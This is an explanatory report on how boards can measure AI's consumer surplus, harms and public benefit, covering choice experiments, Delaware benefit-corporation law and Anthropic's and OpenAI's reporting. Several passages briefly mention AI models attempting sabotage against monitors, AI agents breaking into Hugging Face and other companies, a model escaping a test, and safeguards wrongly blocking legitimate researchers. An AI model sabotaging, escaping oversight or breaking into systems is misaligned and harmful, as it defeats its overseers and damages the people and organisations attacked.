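Most people pay little or nothing for chatbots, so a developer's revenue is a poor guide to what users gain. Economists instead use consumer surplus, which is the value users get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Someone who would pay up to $50 a month for a chatbot that costs $20 has a surplus of $30. If the chatbot is free, the surplus is the whole $50.

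Sales records don't show the most a customer would have paid, so researchers run choice experiments. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked US users whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, for one month in return for a payment. Each person accepted or rejected one offer, picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. People who give up a paid product also stop paying for it. Nguyen explains in *What is generative AI worth?* that the payment they demand therefore already accounts for the price and equals their consumer surplus.

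The researchers fitted a curve to the answers:

share of users who accept a payment of *p* dollars = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *b* ln *p*))

The constants *a* and *b* are the values that best fit the answers. The median payment, which half of users would accept, is e^(−*a*/*b*). To get the average, the researchers added up the share of users who would refuse a payment of each dollar amount from $0 to $500. For example, if 40% of users would refuse $50, the fiftieth dollar adds 40 cents to the average.

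Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson published a widely quoted estimate of this kind in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025. Sex, Drugs and Economics' *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) reproduces their arithmetic:

$98 a month × 82 million users × 12 months ≈ $97 billion a year

OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google together earned about $7 billion in the US from generative AI in 2024, according to an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025).

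The research team has since repeated the survey:

| | 2024 estimate | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users in the US | 82 million | 99 million | 115 million |
| Average value per month | $98 | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median value per month | – | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Consumer surplus per year | $97 billion | $116 billion | $172 billion |

Nguyen reports that the total had reached $183 billion by July 2026. The average value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the growth came from new users.

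The trend is more reliable than the level, because people who exaggerate in one survey will probably exaggerate in the next. A director should still ask which figures a growth rate compares. Stanford HAI reports that the surplus grew 54% in a year to $172 billion, but the growth calculated from the survey team's own totals is 48%.

### How solid is the estimate?

A small group of users accounts for most of the total. If everyone valued AI at the median of $11.48 a month, the surplus in March 2026 would have been $16 billion instead of $172 billion. About 12% of respondents refused even $500. The calculation counts them as accepting $500, which contributes roughly $60 of the $124.50 average. If they would have required $1,000, the average would be about $185 and the total about $255 billion.

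Nobody in the survey had to give anything up, and people may refuse $100 in a questionnaire but take it in real life. In a 2019 study of Facebook and other free services, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Felix Eggers reduced this problem by telling participants that some of them would really have to give up the service in exchange for the money. The AI surveys don't have this check yet. People also tend to demand more for losing a product than they would pay to get it, so asking what they would pay for a month of AI would probably produce a lower figure.

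The main difficulty for a company's board is that the question covers every AI tool at once. If Claude alone disappeared, most of its users could switch to ChatGPT or Gemini, often for free. Respondents used 2.6 AI products on average. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how much users of different tools valued AI, and people who used several tools didn't value it significantly more than those who used one. Both results suggest the products are close substitutes for the average user.

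Suppose Anthropic wanted to calculate its share of the benefit. About 19% of respondents used Claude, which would be roughly 22 million people nationwide. Multiplying that number by $124.50 a month gives $32 billion a year. But if the average Claude user would accept $5 a month to switch to a competitor, the benefit that depends on Anthropic is only $1.3 billion. The $5 is invented, and a developer could find the true figure by asking its users how much they would accept to give up its product while keeping the others.

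Comparing Claude with competitors' free products can understate its benefit, because competitors may have improved those products partly in response to Claude. Developers should use the same baseline for benefit and harm. A company that says its model adds little danger because competitors offer similar ones can't also claim the model's full value to users, since those users could have used the competitors' models instead.

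Consumer surplus also leaves out people who don't use the product. Surveys of users don't count the loss to an illustrator whose work goes to image generators. Sometimes even users would be better off if nobody had the product. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that US students would need to be paid about $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while their fellow students stayed. But on average they would have paid about $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave. An ordinary choice experiment would have counted TikTok as a large benefit. Nobody knows how much of AI's measured value is of this kind, though some students and job applicants probably use AI mainly to keep up with others who do.

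A dollar usually matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. The British government's guidance on evaluating policy suggests weighting gains by income with an exponent of 1.3. Under that rule, an extra dollar for someone living on $25,000 a year counts about six times as much as one for someone on $100,000, because 4^1.3 is about 6. A tool worth $20 a month to the poorer person would do more good than one worth $100 to the richer person. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found only a weak link between income and the value people put on AI, so weighting would greatly raise the measured benefit to poorer users. But they surveyed only Americans, so their total excludes benefits to people in other countries.

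### Putting benefits and harms into the accounts

Monetised impact accounts extend the calculation from users to everyone a company affects. Harvard Business School's Impact-Weighted Accounts project, which began in 2019, developed ways to value a company's effects on customers, employees and the environment in money. In 2020, two of the project's leaders, Ronald Cohen and George Serafeim, reported that of 1,694 companies with an operating profit before depreciation, 252 caused estimated environmental damage larger than that profit.

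Two lines from an account for an invented AI developer show how the method works:

| Effect | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon emissions | 2 million tonnes × $190 | −$380 million |
| Users' time | 50 million hours saved × $30 × 20% | +$300 million |

The 20% is the share of hours that users would not have saved with a competitor's product. The $190 is the damage per tonne that the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2023. With these figures, the two lines add up to a loss of $80 million. At the earlier US government value of $51 a tonne, emissions would cost $102 million, and the company would show a gain of $198 million.

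Social return on investment, a method that a San Francisco charity fund developed in the 1990s, divides the estimated money value of a program's benefits by its cost. Suppose a developer spends $2 million on free AI tutoring, after which 10,000 pupils do better at school. An analyst values each pupil's improvement at $1,000, for a total of $10 million. The analyst then assumes that 40% of the improvement would have happened anyway, which leaves $6 million, and credits half of that to the teachers. The remaining $3 million is 1.5 times the cost. An analyst who instead assumed that 20% would have happened anyway, and credited the teachers with a quarter of the rest, would report a ratio of 3.

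A board can meaningfully rank its own projects by their benefit-cost ratios if it requires the same assumptions for all of them. Ratios from two companies are rarely comparable, because each company chooses its own values and counterfactual.

### Should everything have a price?

Some critics object to the prices themselves. Regulators usually derive the value of a life from how people treat small risks. If workers accept an extra $1,300 a year for a job with a 1 in 10,000 higher chance of death, then 10,000 of them together receive $13 million for an average of one extra death, and a life is valued at that amount. Poorer workers accept less money for the same risk, so a company that used local figures would assign a much lower value to a death in Kenya than to one in California. It can avoid this by using one value for everybody.

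The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson made a deeper objection in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993). She argued that people value different things in different ways, and that a price is the wrong way to value a person, whatever the amount. Defenders of pricing reply that the $13 million helps people with limited money prevent as many deaths as they can, and is not an offer to buy anyone's life. They add that directors who refuse to name a price still act on one, as the delayed release showed. This reply is convincing when a board is choosing between two safeguards, but weaker when a company exposes strangers to danger for its own profit, because the strangers, unlike the workers in the wage studies, neither agreed to the risk nor got paid for it.

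The benefit of privacy is hard to measure in money because people don't put a stable price on it. In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein gave shoppers either a $10 gift card that kept their purchases anonymous or a $12 card that didn't, then offered to exchange it for the other kind. About half of those who started with the anonymous card kept it, but only about one in ten of those who started with the $12 card gave up $2 to become anonymous. An accountant who relied on the first group would therefore put a higher value on privacy than one who relied on the second.

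Democratic goods are even harder to measure. One vote almost never decides an election, so many people might sell theirs for $100 if the law let them. If all of the roughly 150 million US voters did so, the total would be about $15 billion, but few people would say that is what a fair presidential election is worth. Adding up individual prices fails because the value lies in everyone having a vote. It would also give rich people more influence over the result, which equal voting is meant to prevent.

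Supporters of impact accounts argue that an effect without a price tends to be treated as zero. This is a danger when managers see only the total, but a board can count privacy breaches or wrong answers about voting and set limits on them without putting a dollar value on each one.

### What AI companies publish

Frontier AI developers publish a lot of data about their economic effects, but most of it concerns use or capability, which both come before benefit.

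The Anthropic Economic Index, published since February 2025, sorts conversations with Claude by the kind of work involved. In the first report, 37% of about four million conversations concerned software and mathematical work. The index measures use, so directors can learn from it which occupations depend on the product and how that changes, but it counts a conversation the same whether the answer helped or misled the user.

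In *Estimating AI Productivity Gains from Claude Conversations* (2025), Anthropic had Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken without AI, and concluded that Claude cut the time by about 80%. The figure leaves out time people spent checking or correcting the work after the conversation ended. It is also Claude's estimate of its own usefulness, although Anthropic compared some of the time estimates with records from real software projects.

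GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, measures capability. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experienced professionals compare a model's work with an expert's without knowing which is which. In the first results, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the expert on just under half the tasks in a smaller public set. OpenAI reported 71% for its own GPT-5.2 three months later.

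GDPval is named after gross domestic product (GDP) because OpenAI chose occupations from the industries that contribute most to it, but a score of 71% doesn't mean that AI has added anything to GDP. A model could score 100% on tasks that nobody uses it for. The tasks also come with clear instructions and the necessary files, while much of a professional's job is finding out what the client wants. OpenAI's board can still use GDPval to see which jobs its models may soon be able to do, and anticipate harm to workers as well as benefit to customers.

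### Seven hours a week

Time saved looks closer to a real benefit. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and Britain for *AI in Science* and reported that researchers saved nearly seven hours a week with AI and put most of that time back into research. According to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), that average applies only to those who said AI saved them time overall, so multiplying it by the number of all scientists would overstate the total.

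Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, quotes Mihai Codreanu, one of the study's leaders, as saying that 46% of people who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking has five and a quarter hours left.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) separates two meanings of "time saved". On the "stopwatch view", it is the reduction in time spent on the task itself. On the "ledger view", it is the difference in total time between working with and without the tool, counted until somebody uses the result. If a scientist uses a tool to write a paper two hours faster but leaves errors that take up three hours of a reviewer's time, the tool has saved two hours on the stopwatch view but lost one on the ledger view.

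People can also misjudge how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. This is a reason to doubt any figure based on people's impressions, including the seven hours. The experiment doesn't show how much time AI saves now, because the programmers used tools from early 2025 and current ones are far better.

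The survey also shows that later stages of research can limit the benefit of having more ideas. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk. Hall reports that 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. If a laboratory can run only ten experiments a year, it can still run only ten after AI raises its supply of ideas from 20 to 60.

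A longer backlog isn't necessarily bad, because a laboratory with 60 ideas to choose from might pick ten better ones. That depends on how good the new ideas are, which Codreanu told the newsletter writer Annelies Gamble the study didn't examine. He suspected that most were worth considering. But *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that about half of the scientists said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, which could lead to more results but fewer important ones.

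The sample may overstate AI's benefits, since the researchers recruited scientists through online panels, where frequent users of AI may be overrepresented. Several of the researchers also work for Google, which sells AI to scientists, although they published the backlog and the checking time along with the hours saved. A director at a company with similar figures could also ask how many findings other laboratories have confirmed. That number would take years to collect, and it would still need to be compared with the number from similar laboratories that used less AI.

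### One figure or two columns?

A board can subtract its estimate of harm from its estimate of benefit, or report the two separately. Economists who favour a net figure argue that a board already makes this subtraction whenever it releases a model, and that writing it down lets others criticise the judgment. If the two are reported separately, managers can point to whichever looks better, which is the danger Jensen saw in giving managers several aims.

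The case against netting is strongest when the gains and losses fall on different people. At $13 million a life, the $172 billion of consumer surplus equals about 13,000 deaths. A net account would show generative AI breaking even in the US if it killed 13,000 people a year, many of whom might never have used it. Few directors would accept that result as neutral, and courts wouldn't either. The users' gains don't compensate the families of the dead unless somebody transfers money to them.

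Netting also mixes good evidence with bad. In the earlier example, a three-month delay costs the developer $2 billion. If the new model would be worth $4 a month more to each of 20 million users than the best model they could use instead, the delay costs those users 20 million × $4 × 3 = $240 million.

| Effect of the delay | Estimate | Who gains or loses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's income | −$2 billion | Shareholders | Sales forecast |
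| Benefit to users | −$240 million | 20 million users | Choice experiment |
| Chance of disaster | Down 0.3 percentage points | Everyone, including non-users | Staff judgment |

Counting the users' loss raises the break-even damage from $667 billion to about $747 billion. But competitors gain part of what the company loses. If they gain half of the $2 billion, the delay costs society $1.24 billion, and the break-even damage falls to about $413 billion. If the disaster would do $1 trillion of damage, the delay prevents an expected loss of $3 billion and is worth about $1.8 billion to society. If testing lowers the chance of disaster by only 0.03 percentage points, the delay prevents an expected loss of $300 million, and society loses about $940 million overall. Whether the delay benefits society therefore depends on the least reliable row, and a single net figure would hide this.

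Regular board reports work better when they list benefits and harms in separate columns, with the people affected and the quality of the evidence beside each estimate. For a particular decision, directors can calculate the net result under several sets of assumptions, as long as no option breaches a risk threshold the board has already set. If the result is positive under all of them, or negative under all of them, directors can act on it even though each figure is rough. If the sign changes, they know which estimate to investigate before they vote.

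## The public benefit statement required by law

Directors can usually keep their estimates of benefit and harm private, but Delaware requires every public benefit corporation to report to its stockholders on the good it does. The rule covers both Anthropic and OpenAI's business. Delaware created this type of company in 2013, according to CNA.

### What the statement must contain

Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the public benefit named in its charter, but it sets no weights. Directors must consider safety if it is part of the company's purpose, but they can choose almost any value of *w* in the earlier formula, *p* + *w* × *s*.

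Section 366 requires a public benefit statement at least every two years. It has four parts:

1. **Objectives** that the board has set for promoting the public benefit and the interests of affected people.
2. **Standards** that the board has adopted to measure progress.
3. **Facts**, meaning objective information, based on those standards, about the company's success in meeting the objectives.
4. **Assessment** of that success.

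The board chooses both the objectives and the standards, so it can make success easy to report. Suppose an AI developer's board adopts AI safety as an objective and measures progress by the number of safety papers the company's staff publish. It can then report 40 papers, which is an objective fact, and conclude that the company has done well. The statement has all four parts, but stockholders learn nothing from it about how dangerous the company's models are.

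A company only has to give the statement to its stockholders. It doesn't have to publish it, use a third-party standard or get third-party certification unless its charter or bylaws require it. The subchapter sets no penalty for a late or missing statement.

### Who can sue

Only stockholders can sue over how the board balances the three interests. Directors owe no duty to members of the public because of the public's interest in the public benefit. Someone harmed by a model may have a claim under other laws, but can't sue on the ground that the board gave safety too little weight.

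Section 367 also sets a minimum holding for stockholders who sue over balancing. Together they must own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth at least $2 million when that is less. When investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, 2% was worth about $19 billion. Anthropic is now listed, so its stockholders need only $2 million in shares, which was about 24,000 shares at the offering price of $83. OpenAI isn't listed, so its stockholders still need 2%. The minimum applies only to suits over balancing, so a stockholder with a smaller holding can still demand a missing statement.

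Stockholders who do sue are unlikely to win. Directors meet their duty if their decision is informed, disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest in these decisions. Without such a conflict, a failure to balance doesn't count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter says so. This matters because a Delaware company can protect its directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but not for bad faith or disloyalty.

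Law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) concluded in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* that purpose statements, directors' duties and disclosure would barely restrain a company that used public benefit as a pretext for making money. They had more hope for arrangements that change who chooses the directors, such as Anthropic's trust.

Lévesque (2026) is more pessimistic. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, she compares Google, a conventional corporation, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and argues that all three resolve any conflict in favour of financial interests because AI development needs so much capital. It is too strong to say they always do so, since Anthropic held back its Mythos-class models for months and OpenAI's safety committee has delayed releases. But Google DeepMind is not a public benefit corporation and describes its mission in almost the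 same words as the other two, so the wording of a mission statement is poor evidence that the legal form changes anything.

### Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park

In July 2026 a Delaware court explained what the balancing duty means when a board sells control of a company. Greco and Guarnera (2026) describe the case in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*. MPower Financing, a student lender and public benefit corporation, ran short of cash in early 2025 and was about to break the terms of its debts. Two of its lenders offered new money in a deal that would let them raise their stake in the common stock from about 25% to nearly 85%.

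A committee of independent directors hired its own advisers, checked whether anyone else would offer better terms, and accepted the offer. Other stockholders sued, claiming the committee should have sought a higher price.

Since the *Revlon* case in 1986, directors of an ordinary Delaware company have had to seek the highest value reasonably available to stockholders when they sell control. The court held that the *Revlon* rule can't apply to a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh other interests too. It dismissed the claims because the directors had made an informed and disinterested decision.

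The ruling gives a mission-minded board more freedom. If one buyer offers $2 trillion for a frontier AI developer and plans to close its safety team, and another offers $1.8 trillion and would keep the team, a public benefit corporation's board can take the lower offer. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gave Twitter's board as an example of one without that freedom. He said that even if the directors had thought Elon Musk the wrong person to control a public forum, their duty to shareholders required them to accept his offer because it was so far above their advisers' valuation.

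*Drakes Landing* didn't settle what counts as an informed decision, which is the important question for a board with weak measures. The stockholders accepted that the committee was independent and challenged only its search for better terms, so the court didn't have to decide how much directors must know about the public benefit. The court also left open whether, when a board sells control of the company, judges should ask if the balance it struck was within a reasonable range.

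In the hypothetical sale, the directors give up $200 billion for safety. If their only evidence is a manager's opinion that the first buyer would be careless, it is unclear whether a court would consider them informed. Greco and Guarnera sensibly advise boards to gather information on all three interests and record the discussion in their minutes. But minutes prove only that the directors discussed safety, not that their estimates were sound. The law gives directors a reason to ask for some evidence, but much less reason to check its quality.

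### Anthropic's five pillars

Anthropic calls its public benefit its "Company Purpose", a term the Los Angeles Times counted 42 times in the 318-page draft prospectus. On the cover, Anthropic says it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to help ensure a responsible balance between its goals, but it sets no standard for judging that balance. thezvi reads the filing as playing down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Boston 25 News that the real test will come when the public benefit requires sacrifice.

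Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) gives more detail about progress. The company released the 20-page document in October and promised to publish one every year, which is more often and more openly than Delaware requires. The report has five "pillars", and its web page gives a one-line objective for each. For each pillar, the right-hand column below suggests one illustrative figure that could show the company falling short.

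| Pillar | Objective, shortened | Figure that could show failure |
|---|---|---|
| The technical problems of AI safety are solved | Powerful AI without severe, irreversible harms | Share of staged sabotage attempts that monitors miss |
| AI safety is a universal practice backstopped by law | All developers follow safe practices, which regulators enforce | Share of frontier AI developers that let outside evaluators publish freely |
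| AI strengthens democracy and global stability | Democracies lead in AI and use it to serve the public | Share of Claude's answers about voting that are wrong |
| AI expands prosperity and human flourishing | Economic growth that lets everyone pursue a good life | Claude's value to users beyond the best competing product |
| AI's benefits are shared by everyone | Benefits reach people everywhere | Health gains in poor countries, compared with similar places without Claude |

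None of the one-line objectives has a number or a date. Most also describe the state of the world, which makes them hard to use for judging one company. Democracies might keep or lose their lead in AI regardless of what Anthropic does. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, acknowledges in the foreword that the company directly controls outcomes in only some areas and depends on partners in others.

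The figures in her foreword mostly measure services delivered or time saved. For example, cybersecurity workers used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. Readers would learn more from the number of flaws its owners fixed before attackers could use them. The World Health Organization's Africa office now writes its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day, which helps patients only if the response also gets faster or better.

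One example could easily become a measure of benefit. In Burkina Faso, a team with the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, used Claude to turn clinic registers into digital dashboards. The dashboards showed that more than 6,000 women came for prenatal care but only 1,762, fewer than 30%, gave birth with a health worker present. The team is investigating the gap. If Anthropic reported the same percentage next year, alongside the figure for similar clinics without the dashboards, readers could see whether finding the problem led to better care.

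Anthropic also admits in the report that its safeguards still block many legitimate researchers and that checking who they are can take days or weeks, in a passage Davis quotes in *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*. Few companies volunteer this kind of information, but the passage gives no rate, so nobody could use it to tell in 2027 whether the problem had shrunk. A board could ask what share of verified researchers' requests the safeguards wrongly block and what share of staged attacks they miss. Both figures are useful because loosening the safeguards would improve the first and might worsen the second.

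### Pledges that grow with the share price

Anthropic's most precise promises are about money. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, if stockholders approve. At a company valuation of $2 trillion, those shares would be worth about $100 billion. The fund might make large donations to charities or pay particular groups of people directly, such as workers whom AI has harmed. It may not use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political donations.

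The seven founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company matches shares that employees promise to charity. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*, about half of the staff take part, and these pledges together cover roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares.

The board may, but need not, add another 2% of the shares to the fund for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. This rule has two possible readings. If each step is half of the baseline, a company worth three times the baseline has passed four steps, and the board may add 8%. If each step is 50% above the previous one, the company has passed only two, at 1.5 and 2.25 times the baseline, and the board may add 4%.

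These pledges measure spending rather than effect, and they tie charity to the share price. A three-month delay that lowered the company's value would also lower the fund's, so directors who care about the fund have one more reason to release the model. The fund couldn't vote for the delay, because its shares carry no votes while it holds them.

The OpenAI Foundation has a similar problem. It owns about a quarter of OpenAI's business and will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed OpenAI's original plan to free its business from nonprofit control, warned in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that this could lead the foundation to favour speed when caution would be better for the public. The foundation is also starting slowly. OpenAI announced that the foundation expects to invest at least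 $1 billion over the next year, partly towards a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and preparing society for AI. In September 2026, the coalition valued the foundation's stake at close to $200 billion, so $1 billion is about 0.5% of it.

### OpenAI's agreement with California

OpenAI has a stricter duty to publish than Delaware law imposes. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), it agreed to issue "fully public reports at least annually that demonstrate its progress toward its mission" in return for California not opposing its restructuring. Senior managers must also be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and some of the nonprofit's directors must be available twice a year.

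A public official can enforce this promise, unlike Delaware's rule, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco. But the memorandum is less strict about the report's content. It requires no objectives or standards, and its wording assumes there will be progress to demonstrate, so a company that had gone backwards would have trouble writing the report. Delaware's four parts also apply to OpenAI's business, so it could meet both duties with one public document that states its standards and admits any failures.

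Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, points out that the board decides which benefits and harms to report. He also noticed that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings, which he expects will make it hard to hold the directors accountable for safety. The memorandum partly addresses this concern by barring the company's directors from considering stockholders' financial interests on safety questions. But a report on whether AI "benefits all of humanity" could still be mostly about benefits.

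The memorandum sets no date for the first report. OpenAI completed its restructuring on October 28, 2025, and as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have published a report under this promise.

### What campaigners want in the report

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain listed eight topics for OpenAI to cover:

- which decisions count as "safety and security" decisions;
- when the Safety and Security Committee has used its powers, and whether it was involved in the decisions that led to the break-in at Hugging Face;
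- what staff, money and technology the committee has;
- how the committee learned of safety incidents, and what it did about them;
- how directors who sit on both boards handle their divided loyalties;
- how OpenAI would keep its promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that was close to building artificial general intelligence first;
- whether the nonprofit would keep its control if the company listed its shares;
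- how the board decides that a director is independent.

Nearly all of these questions concern how OpenAI makes decisions, so even complete answers wouldn't show whether humanity is better off. The answers would still be useful because readers could check many of them now, while the effects of a safety decision may take years to appear. The coalition also asked for specific numbers on the committee's resources, which readers could compare from one report to the next.

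A count of the committee's interventions would be harder to interpret. Zico Kolter, its chair, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and had caused other delays by asking for more information. A count of zero next year could mean that the models were safer or that the committee was less demanding. OpenAI could reduce this doubt by reporting how many releases the committee reviewed and what evidence led it to ask for each delay.

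Precise promises are much easier to check. OpenAI had agreed that within a year it would appoint a second director who served only the nonprofit. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) argues that the company has ignored the purpose of the agreement, but it accepts that Paul Christiano's appointment in September met this requirement about six weeks before the deadline. Nobody could judge "progress toward its mission" as clearly without first deciding what progress means.

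OpenAI does not seem to have replied publicly to the coalition's list. It has defended its openness about safety incidents, most recently after California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued it on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack. Bonta, whose office had negotiated the memorandum, alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Company spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that OpenAI had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, and notified the affected organisations. He said the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major developer has found.

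No court has tested these allegations. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the attorney general alleges in the complaint that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is right, neither regular meetings nor a promise of annual reports gave the state the facts it wanted. An agreement that specified the information OpenAI had to supply, such as every case in which a model escaped a test, would have left less room for dispute.

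### Glasses, insurance and software

Other listed public benefit corporations have purposes that are much easier to measure. Warby Parker sells glasses and says its public benefit is to provide products and services that promote eye health. For every pair it sells, it pays for another pair for someone in need, and it had distributed more than 8 million pairs this way by the time it listed in 2021. This figure only counts glasses distributed, but researchers can link it to an effect. In a randomised trial published in 2018, tea pickers in India who received free reading glasses increased their output by about 22% more than those who had to wait for them. Warby Parker could reasonably use such a trial to estimate how much its glasses help similar workers. An AI developer would need a separate trial for almost every way people use its model.

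Customers of the insurer Lemonade choose a cause, and the company donates some of the money left over after claims. It gave about $2.3 million for 2021, roughly twice as much as for 2020. A director can check that figure against bank records and compare it with other years, but it measures spending rather than benefit, and it can double just because the company has twice as many customers.

Veeva, which makes software for drug companies, had been publicly traded for more than seven years when it became a public benefit corporation in 2021. Boston 25 News reports that shareholders generally dislike the form because it gives the board more power, but almost all the votes cast at Veeva supported the change. Veeva's chosen purpose is to make its customers' industries more productive and create good jobs, which is close to what a successful software company does anyway. Its directors can therefore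 learn quite a lot about its public benefit from sales and hiring, but Anthropic's directors can't, because selling more of a dangerous model would increase both revenue and risk.

### Outside standards and missing reports

A board that doesn't want to write its own standards can adopt someone else's. B Lab, a nonprofit, certifies companies as B Corps after assessing their effects on workers, customers, communities and the environment. Certification is voluntary and separate from the legal form.

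For years, a company needed 80 points out of 200 across all subjects for B Lab certification, so it could make up for a poor environmental record by treating its workers well. B Lab's 2025 standards instead set minimum requirements in each of seven areas, such as climate, human rights and fair work, which removes the main weakness of a composite rating. But none of the seven areas is about dangerous AI models, so an AI developer's directors would learn little from a certificate about their company's largest risks.

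Some companies don't report at all. Many other US states require benefit corporations, their version of the legal form, to publish a report every year, so researchers can check whether they do. J. Haskell Murray, a law professor, found in *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015) that fewer than one in ten of the companies he examined had published one. The form was new at the time and many of the companies were small, so a large listed company with a legal department would probably do better. Nobody can repeat this check reliably in Delaware, because outsiders can't tell a company that has sent its statement only to stockholders from one that never wrote it.

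### Two statements for one company

Cedar is a fictional AI developer whose charter commits it to safe AI that improves health care. Its board could approve either of these statements for 2026 and 2027, and each has the four parts that section 366 requires.

| Part | Uninformative statement | Statement that could show failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Objectives** | Lead the world in safe AI and widen access to health care | By the end of 2027, catch at least 90% of staged sabotage attempts by AI models, and prevent at least 3 more treatment failures per 1,000 patients than the best competing tool |
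| **Standards** | Safety papers published and people reached | 500 attempts staged by an outside team, and a randomised trial in clinics |
| **Facts** | Staff published 41 papers, and 30 million people in 60 countries used Cedar's free health assistant | Monitors caught 412 of the 500 attempts, or 82%. Cedar's tool prevented 1 more failure per 1,000 patients, with a likely range from 4 more to 2 fewer |
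| **Assessment** | Cedar made strong progress on both objectives | Cedar missed its safety objective. The trial was too small to show whether it met its health objective |

The board could have issued the uninformative statement unchanged even if the monitors had caught only 10% of the attempts and the health assistant had harmed patients. It would have had to revise the other statement, which gives stockholders enough detail to ask why the monitors missed 88 attempts and whether Cedar should release its next model before the monitors improve.

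The better statement could still omit serious incidents. If Cedar's models had broken into 20 companies during those two years, neither column would include this, because the board chose its objectives before anyone knew about the break-ins. The statement must also cover the interests of people the company affects, so the board could add a fixed section listing every serious incident, whether or not it relates to an objective.

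Cedar's managers might also persuade the board to change the standards after a bad result. The board could make this harder with a bylaw that requires an outside standard and annual publication, both of which section 366 allows. It could also keep reporting results under the old standards for a while, as with revised risk thresholds.

Admitting a missed objective adds little legal risk under the balancing duty, because section 365 protects an informed and disinterested decision even if it turns out badly. However, investors can sue over precise claims that are false or misleading, so Cedar's lawyers would want someone to check the 412 figure before the board signed the statement.

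## What happens when pay depends on a measure

Suppose Cedar's board promises the chief executive a bonus if monitors catch at least 90% of staged sabotage attempts next time. The rate will probably rise from 82%, but directors will find it harder to tell what the rise means.

Goodhart's law describes this problem. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it to control something. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

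### How a good indicator goes bad

One cause is that people shift their effort to whatever their bonus depends on. Cedar's engineers could spend the year on the monitors and leave security repairs undone. The monitors would improve, but the company as a whole might be no safer.

Staff can also manipulate the count. They could persuade the outside team to stage easier attempts, or record a doubtful case as a catch. Either would raise the rate without improving the monitors.

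An indicator can stop tracking the goal even if everyone works honestly on the right task. Suppose monitors that caught more staged attempts have always caught more real ones too. If engineers spend a year tuning the monitors against staged attempts, the monitors may come to rely on features found only in those attempts. In the early 1980s, the British government tried to control inflation by setting targets for growth in the money supply, and the earlier relationship between the two similarly broke down.

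An audit of the records would catch the manipulation, but it would find nothing wrong in the other two cases.

### Paying for two tasks when one is hard to measure

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed how effort shifts between tasks in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In a simple version of their model, a manager works on revenue, which is easy to measure, and on safety, which is hard to measure.

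- **Effort.** The manager spends *x* extra hours a week on revenue and *y* extra hours on safety, compared with what they would do on a fixed salary. A negative *y* means less safety work than that.
- **Value.** The company gains *V*₁ from each extra hour on revenue and *V*₂ from each extra hour on safety.
- **Cost.** The extra work costs the manager ½*x*² + ½*y*² + *kxy* in fatigue and lost free time. The number *k*, between 0 and 1, shows how strongly the tasks compete. When it is above 0, more work on revenue makes each hour of safety work more tiring.
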